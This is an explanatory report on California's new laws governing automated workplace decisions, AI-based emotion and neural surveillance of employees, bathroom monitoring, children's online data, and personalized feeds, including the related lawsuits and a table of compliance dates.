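The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, wants a person to answer for decisions that can cost someone their income. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) that the bill and three other workplace laws Newsom signed that day would "ensure human oversight over this technology". Sen. Jerry McNerney argued in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that employers were increasingly using AI to raise productivity and cut costs. A fault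 in widely used software can affect thousands of employees at once, far more than the one team usually affected by a manager's mistake.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. In a statement quoted by WilmerHale, it said the bill's "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" would make compliance difficult.

The criticism of "primarily" is fair. If a manager already doubted an employee and then saw a low score, nobody can say exactly how much the score mattered, but the employer may have to prove it was not the main reason. "Disciplinary decision" is also undefined, so employers must guess whether it includes an informal warning.

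The definition of an ADS is also broad. SB 947 excludes calculators and databases but does not mention spreadsheets, which AB 1018 excluded by name. A spreadsheet that ranks salespeople by a formula could therefore count as "data analytics" that assists a decision.

But an employer can avoid most of this uncertainty with little extra work by treating every dismissal that began with a software flag as primarily automated. Each dismissal would then need one documented check and one short notice, and careful employers already keep records of why they dismiss people. It would be more work for a company that automatically issues thousands of minor warnings, where employees are also most likely to suffer from an unnoticed error.

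### Does human review catch errors?

SB 947 assumes that a human reviewer will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. Research gives only limited support for that.

People often trust an automated aid too much, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without one.

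Reviewers do better when they have information that the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with callers' accounts and case records. This is the best evidence for SB 947's approach, and it suggests that reviewers should look beyond the data the software used.

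Adding a person does not reliably improve decisions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A manager may know much more than the software about why an employee's output fell, so review could help with dismissals, though the experiments did not test that directly.

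Human review can also make a bad system look safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for faulty software onto the people who operate it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show first that the software suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

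SB 947 has no such requirement. It does not set a minimum time for a review, require reviewers to be trained or independent, or make employers record how often reviewers disagree with the software. That disagreement rate would be easy to collect and would help the Labor Commissioner find employers whose reviewers approve everything.

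## How may employers monitor workers?

California employers may still record calls, film workplaces, track locations and count keystrokes, but two laws that Newsom signed on September 30 prohibit a few specific practices. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI to judge employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. AB 1331 bars them from monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms. Neither law specifies a start date, so both take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before SB 947's limits on automated discipline and dismissal.

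### What AB 1883 prohibits

The enacted text on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site defines a workplace surveillance tool as any system, application or device that collects employees' data, communications, actions, biometrics or behavior by means other than a person watching directly. That covers cameras, microphones, location trackers and time-tracking software, and probably badge readers and warehouse scanners too. Using such a tool is not illegal in itself. An employer violates AB 1883 only if the tool uses AI on employees for one of two purposes:

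- recognizing, inferring or predicting a person's emotional state;
- collecting neural data, which comes from measuring activity in the brain, spinal cord or other nerves.

The official summary says the bill prohibits these practices "among other things", but the statute lists no others. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg also notes in *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* that the bill is not a general ban on surveillance.

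A headset that measures brain waves collects neural data, but a camera system that detects tiredness from a driver's drooping eyelids does not, because neural data excludes anything inferred from other kinds of information. Using the camera could still violate the first ban if tiredness counts as an emotional state. The law does not define that term, so it is unclear whether it includes fatigue, stress or concentration. An employee's consent does not make either practice legal.

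AB 1883 applies to private employers of any size and to state and local government, including the University of California. It protects only employees, although the March version also covered independent contractors. It does not cover job applicants, so a company may still use AI to judge an applicant's mood in a video interview, subject to discrimination law.

The main exception lets employers use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". Read naturally, it permits even a tool that measures brain waves, such as a cap that warns a mining company when a truck driver is getting drowsy. But the law does not require the tool to work or the danger to be serious, so a call center could claim it detects stressed agents to protect their health. Courts should be skeptical of that argument, because it would permit much of what the law forbids. AB 1883 has the same narrow exemption as SB 947 for aircraft,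 defense and space work under federal requirements.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, but prosecutors' power to do so expires on January 1, 2029 unless legislators extend it. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and a court can add punitive damages. The law does not specify whether each employee or each use of the tool counts as a violation. For a call center with 200 agents, the maximum penalty would be $100,000 if each agent counted as one violation. If each agent took 50 scored calls a day and every call counted, the maximum would be $5 million a day.

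Employees cannot sue directly under AB 1883. The California Hospital Association reports that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right. The bill still has a clause saying that "an employee" may recover the penalty, probably left over from the earlier text. As with SB 947, employees may be able to sue on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act.

### How well the technology works

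Emotion recognition software for voices typically measures features such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, or learns which features matter. Developers train it on recordings that people have labeled "angry", "happy" and so on, and it estimates which label best fits a new recording. Other systems analyze facial movements, heart rate or sweat.

The labels usually record how speakers sounded to listeners rather than what they felt, so even a system that copied listeners perfectly would misjudge someone whose voice does not match her mood. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, has struggled with technology that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse.

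Software has also had trouble matching listeners' judgments of emotion. *1st Place Solution to Odyssey Emotion Recognition Challenge Task1* (Chen et al., 2024) describes the system that won a contest to sort natural speech into eight emotional categories. The system chose the same label as the listeners 37% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but closer agreement with listeners would not show that they can identify what a speaker feels.

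Facial expressions have a similar problem. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the research and found that people express the same emotion in very different ways. Barrett has said that when people are angry, they scowl less than 30% of the time, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

There is also some evidence of racial bias. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. The products have probably changed since then, but an employer cannot assume a new one is free of this bias without testing it.

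Neural sensing usually relies on electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny voltages from large groups of brain cells. Software filters out interference from blinking and muscle movement, then measures the signal's strength at different frequencies. For example, slower waves tend to become stronger as people get drowsy. A model uses such patterns to estimate whether someone is tired or concentrating, but this estimate does not reveal what they are thinking.

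Published accuracy figures for EEG can be too high. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire et al., 2024) examined studies that used EEG to detect diseases. Most had split each person's recording into segments and put some in the training data and others in the test data. A model could then do well by recognizing the person instead of the disease, and accuracy fell sharply on people the model had never seen. A company that split its data this way when testing a workplace EEG headset would also overstate the headset's accuracy on new employees.

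### What legislators removed from AB 1883

The bill originally covered several other kinds of surveillance. The table compares the enacted law with the bill's March and May versions. A committee analysis on CalMatters' site describes the March version, and the California State Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) describes the May version.

| Practice | March 2026 | May 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
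| Judging emotions | Banned | Banned | Banned if the tool uses AI |
| Collecting neural data | Banned | Banned | Banned if the tool uses AI |
| Analyzing how people walk | Banned | Banned for inferences about a person | Not covered |
| Facial recognition | Banned except for unlocking devices and doors | Banned for inferences used to discipline or dismiss | Not covered |
| Inferring legally protected activity, such as union organizing | Banned | Banned | Not covered |
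| Inferring traits such as religion or disability | Banned | Banned, with exceptions | Not covered |

The ban on inferring protected activity may be the biggest loss. Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, who wrote the bill, cited a Whole Foods map that used predictive analytics to track which stores were most likely to unionize, and a product that offers employers a "union vulnerability index". SB 947's bans on inferring protected traits and on punishing predicted union activity will partly fill the gap starting in July 2027. Federal labor law also limits spying on organizers.

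AB 1883 does not require employers to tell employees about monitoring. Bryan's 2025 bill, AB 1221, would have required 30 days' notice before an employer introduced a surveillance tool, but it died in committee. The CCPA's notice rules still apply to the employers it covers.

### What AB 1331 prohibits

AB 1331, as enacted by the California Legislature, bars employers from using a surveillance tool to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom unless a court orders it. Employees may also leave such tools behind when they enter a bathroom. This right is not expressly limited to workplace bathrooms, so it appears to let a delivery driver leave a tracking device in the van when using a gas station's bathroom. The right does not apply to employees who must by law stay available during breaks, such as some security guards.

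Employers do not break the law if an employee chooses to bring in a device. They can also require employees to carry a badge or personal alarm for identification, safety or unlocking a bathroom, as long as the device does not detect or record sound or video and has no built-in or attached AI. The law does not treat smoke detectors or weapon scanners as surveillance tools.

Even before AB 1331, California's Labor Code prohibited employers from making audio or video recordings of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms. The new law extends the bathroom ban to other monitoring, such as location tracking and motion sensors. It applies whether or not the tool uses AI, although the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes it as a ban on "any AI surveillance" in bathrooms.

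Employers can also still check an employee's "one-time entry and exit", so a badge reader can show that someone entered at 10:02 and left at 10:09. Even without a reader, a warehouse can estimate how long a break lasted from the gap between two scans. The 2025 version described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would have banned collecting data on how often employees used bathrooms and other private areas, but the final law has no such rule.

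That version also covered locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an even earlier version that also included lounges, smoking areas and anywhere else employees gathered off duty at work. Legislators removed all these places, along with employees' rights to leave devices behind during off-duty hours and to sue. The enforcers and the maximum penalty are the same as under AB 1883.

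### A call center after January 1

If a company records its workers' calls, tracks their keystrokes and uses AI to score their tone, most of this monitoring remains lawful, but the tone scoring may not be.

| Practice | Under AB 1883 and AB 1331 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recording calls | Allowed | Recording does not judge emotions, but wiretapping law may require everyone's consent |
| A supervisor listens and rates an agent's warmth | Allowed | A person makes the judgment |
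| AI checks whether the agent read a required notice | Allowed | The software looks for words, not feelings |
| AI measures speaking speed and interruptions | Probably allowed | These describe speech, unless the software uses them to infer a mood |
| AI labels the agent "frustrated" | Prohibited | Frustration is an emotional state |
| AI scores the agent's empathy | Probably prohibited | The score usually depends on an inference about feelings |
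| AI judges only the customer's mood | Probably allowed | The company is not using the tool on an employee |
| Counting keystrokes | Allowed | Counting does not judge emotions |
| AI infers stress from typing rhythm | Probably prohibited | Stress is probably an emotional state |
| Tracking a headset's location in the bathroom | Prohibited, unless the agent chose to bring it | AB 1331 covers location trackers |

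The empathy score is the hardest case. The company could argue that it measures a skill, how considerate the agent sounds to customers, rather than what she feels. That argument is stronger if the software counts specific phrases, such as apologies, than if it analyzes her tone. The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. It distinguishes detecting a raised voice from inferring anger, and California courts could draw the same distinction.

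The company may also need to conduct a risk assessment under the CCPA. SB 947 would apply from July 2027 if a low score led to discipline.

### The unions' case and the employers' objections

In their March letter, labor groups argued that AI surveillance differs from ordinary cameras because it runs continuously and doesn't need a person to watch the footage. They also warned that software trained on biased data could label some ways of speaking "aggressive". Bryan said call centers for MetLife and Humana had used Cogito, a program that monitored agents' tone and showed supervisors which agents had received the most suggestions.

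The argument about accuracy is strong today, but if the technology improves, that argument will weaken and the privacy argument will get stronger, because software that reliably detects employees' feelings reveals more about them. An employee who stays polite while annoyed has done her job, and her employer has little reason to know how she felt.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the broader March bill. They said an ordinary security camera could violate the ban on identifying protected activity just by filming it. They also wanted to keep tools that detect calls for help, unsafe driving and theft, or that analyze how employees walk to help organize a warehouse better. The amendments addressed most of these objections by adding the safety exception and removing the bans on facial recognition, gait analysis and inferring protected activity. A concern remains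 about tools that flag inappropriate behavior toward customers. Employers can still use software to search for insults, but an employer that wants to detect a hostile tone has reason to worry because the bill doesn't define "emotional state".

As enacted, AB 1883 restricts productivity monitoring and control of access to worksites only if the tool also infers emotions or collects neural data, and it gives employees no direct right to sue. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says instead that the bill severely restrains both practices and lets employees sue.

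Fisher Phillips, a firm that represents employers, raised concerns about AB 1331 in *The 3 Biggest Concerns for California Employers*. It argued that cameras in breakrooms and cafeterias help prevent violence and harassment, and asked how the bill would apply to remote employees and to managers without fixed breaks. Limiting the bill to bathrooms resolved most of these concerns.

The CCPA and older recording laws already applied to some workplace monitoring, although Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. These laws mostly require notice or consent, or protect particular places and conversations, and an employee who needs the job can rarely refuse consent.

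### The bargaining over the bills

AB 1883 and AB 1331 were among nine AI bills that unions wanted Newsom to sign. According to Johnson, labor leaders said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Unions began pressing him in February, after he had vetoed SB 7, the predecessor of SB 947. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an earlier version of Johnson's article, quotes a September letter in which AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the nine bills "a floor" for protecting workers.

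Newsom signed seven of them and vetoed two that would have protected healthcare workers. He issued signing messages with both surveillance bills, and his announcement highlighted the bathroom ban as protecting employees' privacy. The unions' campaign may have helped persuade him to sign the two bills, but legislators had already removed most of what employers opposed in them. An AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

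## What must online services do about children's data and automated feeds?

From January 1, 2027, two new laws will limit how online services treat young Californians. AB 2246 requires services that children are likely to use to collect less data about them, give them private settings by default, and take reasonable steps to protect them from harm. AB 1709 bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 personalized feeds or autoplay videos. Google, Meta and TikTok have sued to block AB 1709.

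### Why California replaced the 2022 Act

The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 drew on a similar British law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026). From July 1, 2024, the start date in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, businesses would have had to estimate children's ages, give them private default settings and limit the use of their data. They would also have had to write an impact assessment for each service children were likely to use, describing how the service could harm them and how the business would reduce the risk. The assessment would have had to cover harmful content as well as data.

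NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect, and a federal district judge blocked all of it in 2023. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, kept the block on the impact assessments because they probably violated the First Amendment. The Act would have required companies to tell the state which content might harm children and then shield children from it, making the companies act as censors. An assessment limited to data practices, such as how long a game stores a child's location, is easier to defend. CalPrivacy's risk assessments are of that kind and still apply to many businesses that knowingly handle the data of children under 16.

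The appeals court sent most of the other rules back to the district judge, who blocked the whole Act again. In March 2026, an appeals panel lifted much of the second block in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2026). Anyone who brings a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its applications, must show what the law covers and that a substantial share of those applications are unconstitutional. NetChoice had not done that for the Act's coverage or its age-estimation rule. But the panel continued to block the Act's limits on using children's data and its limits on "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices, because their wording was too vague.

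Legislators can fix vague wording more easily than a conflict with free speech. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the state in court, pointed out in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the phrase "best interests of children" appeared only in exceptions, so legislators could remove it and keep the rules. Ariel Fox Johnson (2026) also saw the rulings as a guide for legislators in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, and AB 2246 follows that guide closely.

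| Part of the 2022 Act | What the Ninth Circuit did | What AB 2246 does |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Kept the block in 2024 on free speech grounds | Drops them |
| Definition of services "likely to be accessed by children" | Lifted the block in 2026 | Keeps it |
| Age estimation | Lifted the block in 2026 | Keeps it |
| Limits on profiling, collecting and reusing data | Kept the block in 2026 because of vague wording | Keeps most of them and removes the "best interests" exceptions |
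| Ban on dark patterns | Kept the block in 2026 because of vague wording | Keeps the part about personal data and privacy |
| 90 days to correct a violation | Kept the block in 2024 | Drops it |

Some of the 2022 Act's remaining rules, including private default settings, could take effect as early as April 2, 2026, according to Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). AB 2246 repeals them and enacts its own versions.

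### Which services AB 2246 covers

AB 2246 defines a child as anyone under 18. In the enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), it applies to a business whose online service, product or feature children are reasonably likely to use, judged by six indicators:

- the service is directed to children under the federal children's privacy law;
- reliable evidence shows that a significant number of children routinely use it;
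- it carries advertisements marketed to children;
- it is substantially similar to a service that many children routinely use;
- it has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities;
- the company's own research shows that children are a significant part of its audience.

These indicators cover far more than children's apps. A music streaming service or a casual puzzle game could meet several of them even if most of its customers are adults. AB 2246 does not set a number for "significant" or specify how many indicators a service must meet.

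The law also uses the CCPA's definition of a business, so it does not cover companies too small for the CCPA or most nonprofits. It exempts broadband and telephone services, and the delivery or use of a physical product.

### Children's data and default settings

A business must either estimate users' ages with a level of certainty that fits the risks of its data practices or give everyone the protections meant for children. It must set children's default privacy settings to "a high level of privacy", explain its policies in language children can understand, and offer tools for using their privacy rights. If the service lets a parent or anyone else track a child's location, it must give the child an obvious signal during the tracking.

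AB 2246's main data rule bars a business from collecting, selling, sharing or keeping a child's personal information unless it needs the information to provide something the child is actively and knowingly using. The rule has exceptions for legal duties and official investigations, but not for consent. The CCPA already required permission before a business sold or shared the data of someone it knew was under 16. Under AB 2246, permission does not make an unnecessary sale legal, and the rule also protects 16- and 17-year-olds.

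Other rules apply to particular uses:

- **Profiling.** A business may not analyze or predict a child's interests, behavior or other traits by default, unless it has appropriate safeguards and the profiling is necessary for the service the child is using or for the child's safety, privacy or education.
- **Precise location.** By default, a business may collect this only when it is strictly necessary for what the child requested, and only for as long as necessary. The child must see an obvious sign throughout.
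- **New purposes.** A business may not use a child's data for a reason other than the one for which it collected the data. There are exceptions for safety, security, measurement, auditing and "system improvement", which a company might argue includes training AI.
- **Age data.** A business may not use information it collected to estimate age for anything else, or keep it longer than the estimate requires.

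For example, a running app with many teenage users can record a 15-year-old's route while she runs, because she asked it to, as long as the screen shows that it is tracking her. It cannot keep recording after she stops, or sell the route to an advertiser. If it shows her runs to strangers by default, it would have trouble defending that setting as highly private.

The dark patterns rule is missing an "or". It bans using dark patterns to make children provide more personal information than the service reasonably needs "to forego privacy protections", where "or" should come before "to forego". The 2022 Act had the same omission. A court would probably read the missing word in, because the sentence makes little sense without it.

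### What "reasonable steps" means

AB 2246 also adds a duty to take "reasonable steps" to prevent four kinds of harm to children:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy rights that other laws protect;
- discrimination that other laws prohibit.

The law does not define "reasonable steps", but the wording resembles negligence law, where courts ask what a sensible business would have done given the likelihood and seriousness of harm and the cost of preventing it. Under that approach, a game that lets adults send private messages to 10-year-olds should at least turn those messages off by default, because the danger is obvious and the fix is cheap. A company would not be liable just because a child came to harm. The Attorney General may adopt regulations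 that clarify the duty.

The duty does not require a business to monitor or remove what other people post, restrict lawful speech, or rank content in a particular way. Under a separate clause, the data and privacy rules do not require a business to keep a child from seeing any piece of media.

These clauses respond to the 2024 ruling but may not fully solve the problem. If videos about extreme dieting cause a child severe distress, a company cannot easily separate the harm done by the videos from the harm done by the design that kept showing them. The state would have a stronger case if the harm involved contact from strangers, spending or exposed location data, because it would not need to judge any content.

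### Contracts that a child can void

A child can void any provision of a contract that the child or a parent entered into "as a result of a design feature" of a covered service. This includes the service's terms of use. California law already lets minors cancel many contracts they make themselves, so the main change is that they can also cancel terms a parent accepted.

AB 2246 does not define "design feature". An "I agree" button is a design feature, and almost every online contract results from one, so on the broadest reading children could void nearly any term. On a narrower reading, the design must have influenced the child's decision, as when a countdown clock pressures a child into a subscription. The narrower reading gives more meaning to the words "as a result of", but companies cannot assume it will apply.

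The most useful provision to void may be an arbitration clause, which requires customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Only the Attorney General and other public prosecutors can sue a company under AB 2246 itself, but a child who sued under another law could ask the court to disregard the clause. The company would probably argue that federal arbitration law overrides AB 2246.

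They can seek a court order and up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one, twice the 2022 Act's amounts. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Companies no longer get 90 days to correct the problem first.

### How a personalized feed works

AB 1709 covers websites, services and apps that offer an "addictive feed" as a significant part of what they do, according to the law firm Orrick's tracker of state laws. They may not provide anyone under 16 with an "addictive feature," meaning a psychologically exploitative feature that is intended to maximize engagement and foreseeably leads to compulsive use. The law lists two such features, addictive feeds and autoplay, and lets regulators add others.

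*California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) also lists infinite scroll. An earlier version of the bill mentioned endless scroll and notifications, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but Orrick's summary of the final law does not. So a page that keeps loading posts in time order would probably be legal unless regulators restrict infinite scroll.

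The definition of an addictive feed comes from SB 976, a 2024 law on children's social media. With several exceptions, it covers user posts that a service recommends, selects or prioritizes using information about the viewer or their device. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how such feeds work. A platform first removes content that breaks its rules. Software then uses a person's past behavior and other data to predict how likely they are to "like" each remaining post, comment on it or watch it to the end. It combines these predictions into a score for each post and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

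In a made-up example, a platform counts a like as 1 point, a comment as 5 and a finished video as 2. Its software predicts that a girl has a 10% chance of liking a dance video, a 2% chance of commenting and a 60% chance of finishing it, so the video scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.4. A news clip with chances of 5%, 1% and 20% scores 0.5, so the dance video comes first. A classmate with different predicted chances may see the opposite order. If the platform based its predictions only on the average behavior of all its users, both would see the same list and neither feed would be personalized.

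The table applies the definition to a 14-year-old's account.

| What she sees | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New posts from accounts she follows, in time order | Yes | She asked for those posts |
| The same popular videos that everyone sees | Yes | The ranking uses no information about her |
| Results for a search she has just typed | Yes, if the platform does not tie the search to her or her device | Searches have their own exception |
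| Posts from accounts she follows, sorted by what she is likely to enjoy | Probably not | The order depends on her past behavior |
| Videos like those she has watched to the end | No | The platform chose them using her history |
| The next video in one creator's series, when she taps it | Yes | The order already existed and nothing plays automatically |
| The same video, starting automatically | No | This is autoplay |

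### What platforms must do for users under 16

A platform can let someone under 16 have an account without the banned features. Otherwise, it must delete the account and the associated personal information, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Users who are 16 or 17 remain under SB 976, which allows a personalized feed if a parent gives verifiable consent. Under AB 1709, parents of children under 16 cannot consent to one. Fines can reach $50,000 per affected minor, according to Rijo's *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (2026).

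To apply these rules, platforms must know which users are under 16. They will first use an age signal required by another law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. From January 2027, Apple, Google and other makers of operating systems must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up a device. The device then sends apps only the user's age bracket. App developers must treat that signal as the main evidence of age unless they have clear and convincing information that it is wrong.

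Devices set up before 2027 may not have an age signal until July 1, 2027, six months after AB 1709 takes effect. A platform that cannot get a signal must instead follow SB 976, which will require it to reasonably determine, under regulations from the Attorney General, that a user is not a minor. In its November 10 update, Orrick still described those regulations as forthcoming.

AB 1709 began as a much stricter bill. In April it barred anyone under 16 from having an account on a platform with an addictive feed (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)*, 2026). EFF argued in July that the amended bill was still a social media ban for under-16s, because a platform could keep them as users only by removing the features it regulates. EPIC (2026), which had asked for the amendments, praised legislators for regulating design while preserving young people's access.

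EPIC's description fits the text better, since a 14-year-old can still post, search and follow friends. But EFF could be right in practice if platforms decide that deleting young users' accounts is cheaper than building them a second version of the service.

### Ads and age checks on companion chatbots

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, also relies on the device signal for companion chatbots, unless the operator gives every user the protections meant for children. An operator that bans minors must still publish a general description of how it checks ages.

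The law also limits targeted advertising to children, as Technology Law notes. Its July 2027 restrictions on the use of children's chats support that limit. If a 13-year-old tells a chatbot about her acne, the operator could not use that conversation to target her with skin cream ads, though an ad shown to every user would not depend on her data.

### Do age checks mean more data from everyone?

A platform cannot identify its 15-year-old users without also checking the ages of adults. According to Meta's complaint, as reported by Rijo, AB 1709 bars a platform from offering the restricted features to users of any age unless it has an age verification system. EFF therefore warned that the bill threatened the privacy and free speech of all Californians. People who want to read or post anonymously have the most to lose if a check requires an identity document or a face scan, and a database of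 such records would attract thieves.

California chose a device signal that gives apps an age bracket instead of a name or a birth date. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the signal as "non-identifying" because of this. Where AB 2246 applies, a business also may not keep age data or use it for anything else.

This is a good answer for the signal but not for the fallback. The signal protects privacy because it relies on the age someone types in, but this also lets a 12-year-old who sets up her own phone claim to be 30. If the Attorney General's regulations require stronger proof when there is no signal, platforms will probably have to collect more information from adults as well. If the regulations accept a typed birthday, they will protect privacy but miss many children. EFF's objection will be much stronger if the regulations require stronger proof.

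AB 2246 and SB 1119 avoid part of this conflict by letting a company skip the check if it protects everyone. AB 1709 requires a bigger sacrifice, since a company can skip the check only if it also stops offering personalized feeds and autoplay to adults.

### Is a personalized feed protected speech?

The First Amendment protects an editor's choice of what to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's content moderation, such as removing hate speech, as that kind of choice. It did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects feeds that respond only to what users do online.

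On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block SB 976's feed rules while suits by Meta, TikTok and Google continue. He found that the companies had not shown their personalized feeds to be expressive, and called the feed "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests. People write moderation standards that reflect a view of what is harmful, but when the software shows someone cat videos, nobody at the company has judged those videos to be good.

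The companies answered that their employees design and monitor the software and choose its goals. Davila replied that a goal such as keeping people engaged does not itself convey a message. That is convincing for software that only predicts what will hold someone's attention, but less so if engineers deliberately rank educational videos higher, because that order reflects the company's opinion of what is worth watching. Even then, a platform could promote educational videos to all its young users without consulting any child's history. The rules restrict the data used in the ranking and leave the platform free to favor any message.

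TikTok says that bookstores, TV networks and streaming services also select content to suit people's preferences, according to *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (Ortutay, 2026). Streaming is the best comparison, because streaming services also study what each customer watches. SB 976's definition covers only media that users generate or share, so most of those services fall outside it. The companies could therefore argue that the state is singling them out.

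If higher courts treat these feeds as speech, California will have to justify the restriction with evidence. Legislators found that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and that more than a third of them say they use it constantly. They also relied on the Surgeon General's warnings about depression and poor sleep. These findings show heavy use and reason for concern, but not how much of the harm comes from personalized feeds. Companies' internal research may be better evidence. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored AB 1709, says that platforms "engineered their products to hook children" and that the companies' own researchers proved it worked.

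### The lawsuits against AB 1709

Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate federal suits against AB 1709 on November 4, 2026. Google and Meta sued in the Northern District of California, where Davila sits, and TikTok sued in the Central District. Each company challenges the law only as it applies to its own services. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in the SB 976 litigation that courts must examine each company's feed individually, so a win for Meta would not automatically protect TikTok.

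In its complaint, Meta challenges the limits on feeds and autoplay on free speech grounds. It also argues that Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, overrides both limits and the duty to delete accounts. California can respond that AB 1709 regulates how a platform uses children's data and designs its product, regardless of what the posts contain. The account deletion rule may be harder to defend that way because it concerns who can use the service. Meta does not challenge the age verification rule, which worries EFF most.

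Davila's order helps the state but does not decide these cases. It concerned a law that lets parents consent to personalized feeds, and it did not involve autoplay, account deletion or Section 230. It was also preliminary, and the judge in TikTok's case does not have to follow it.

Meta presents its own limits for teenagers, including a two-hour limit, as a better alternative to the law. Rijo points out that many of those limits come from a settlement Meta made with California in August. That makes them weaker evidence that companies will protect children voluntarily, but they are still relevant because a court may ask whether the state could protect children while restricting speech less.

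Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told the Associated Press that it was reviewing the suits and would defend the state's laws. By early December, no rulings on those suits had been reported, nor had any suits against AB 2246 or SB 1119. AB 1709 will take effect on January 1 unless a court blocks it. NetChoice could still sue over AB 2246, which keeps the definition of covered services that NetChoice challenged in the 2022 Act. The Ninth Circuit rejected that challenge because NetChoice had not built a sufficient record, so a better-documented one could succeed.

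## What must a business do, by when, and who enforces it?

Most of the new duties start on January 1, 2027. The main exception is SB 947, whose rules on automated discipline and dismissal start on July 1. Public agencies and prosecutors enforce nearly all of these laws, and individuals can sue under only a few.

The enacted text of SB 947 on GovBuddy sets the July date, and AB 883 sets the same date for its provisions on officials and judges. GovBuddy's *AB 566* (2025) gives the browser law's date as January 1, 2027. AB 1609, AB 1883 and AB 1331 don't specify a date, so they follow the default in the state constitution, which is the first January 1 after 90 days have passed since enactment. A bill signed on September 30 would take effect the next January 1, because the 90 days end on December 29.

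Several laws in the table rely on the CCPA's fines, which are up to $2,663 per violation, or up to $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves the data of someone the business knows is under 16. Both amounts rise with inflation and will change in January 2027. "CCPA business" means a company that meets one of the CCPA's three size tests.

| Law | Start | Who is covered | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can individuals sue? |
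|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 923, deletion | January 1, 2027 | CCPA businesses | CalPrivacy, Attorney General | CCPA fine | No |
| CalPrivacy's ADMT rules | January 1, 2027 | CCPA businesses using ADMT for significant decisions | CalPrivacy, Attorney General | CCPA fine | No |
| AB 566, browser opt-out signal | January 1, 2027 | CCPA businesses that make browsers | CalPrivacy, Attorney General | CCPA fine | No |
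| AB 883, data brokers | January 1, 2027; officials' provisions July 1 | Data brokers | CalPrivacy; public lawyers on behalf of officials | $200 a day per request | No |
| SB 690, website tracking | January 1, 2027 | Private companies with websites or apps | Attorney General, for online pen register claims | $5,000 per violation or triple damages | Not for those claims; other CIPA claims remain |
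| AB 2561, privacy settings | January 1, 2027 | Makers of apps and operating systems | None named; probably public prosecutors under the Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 under that law | Only after losing money or property |
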